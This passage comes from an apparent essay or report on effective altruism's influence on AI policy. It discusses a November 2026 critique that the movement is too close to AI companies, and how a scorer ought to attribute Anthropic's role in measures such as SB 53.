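The newest criticism comes from the opposite direction to Cowen's. On November 19, 2026, Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and that others should take the lead. The criticism is too recent for events to have made it outdated. The April posts raised a similar worry, that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent and that the community barely exists independently of it. If that is right, it affects the scores. Anthropic is a source of one measure in the table, a signatory of three more and a supporter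 of SB 53, and a scorer has to decide how much of that to attribute to advocates' influence rather than the company's own interests.
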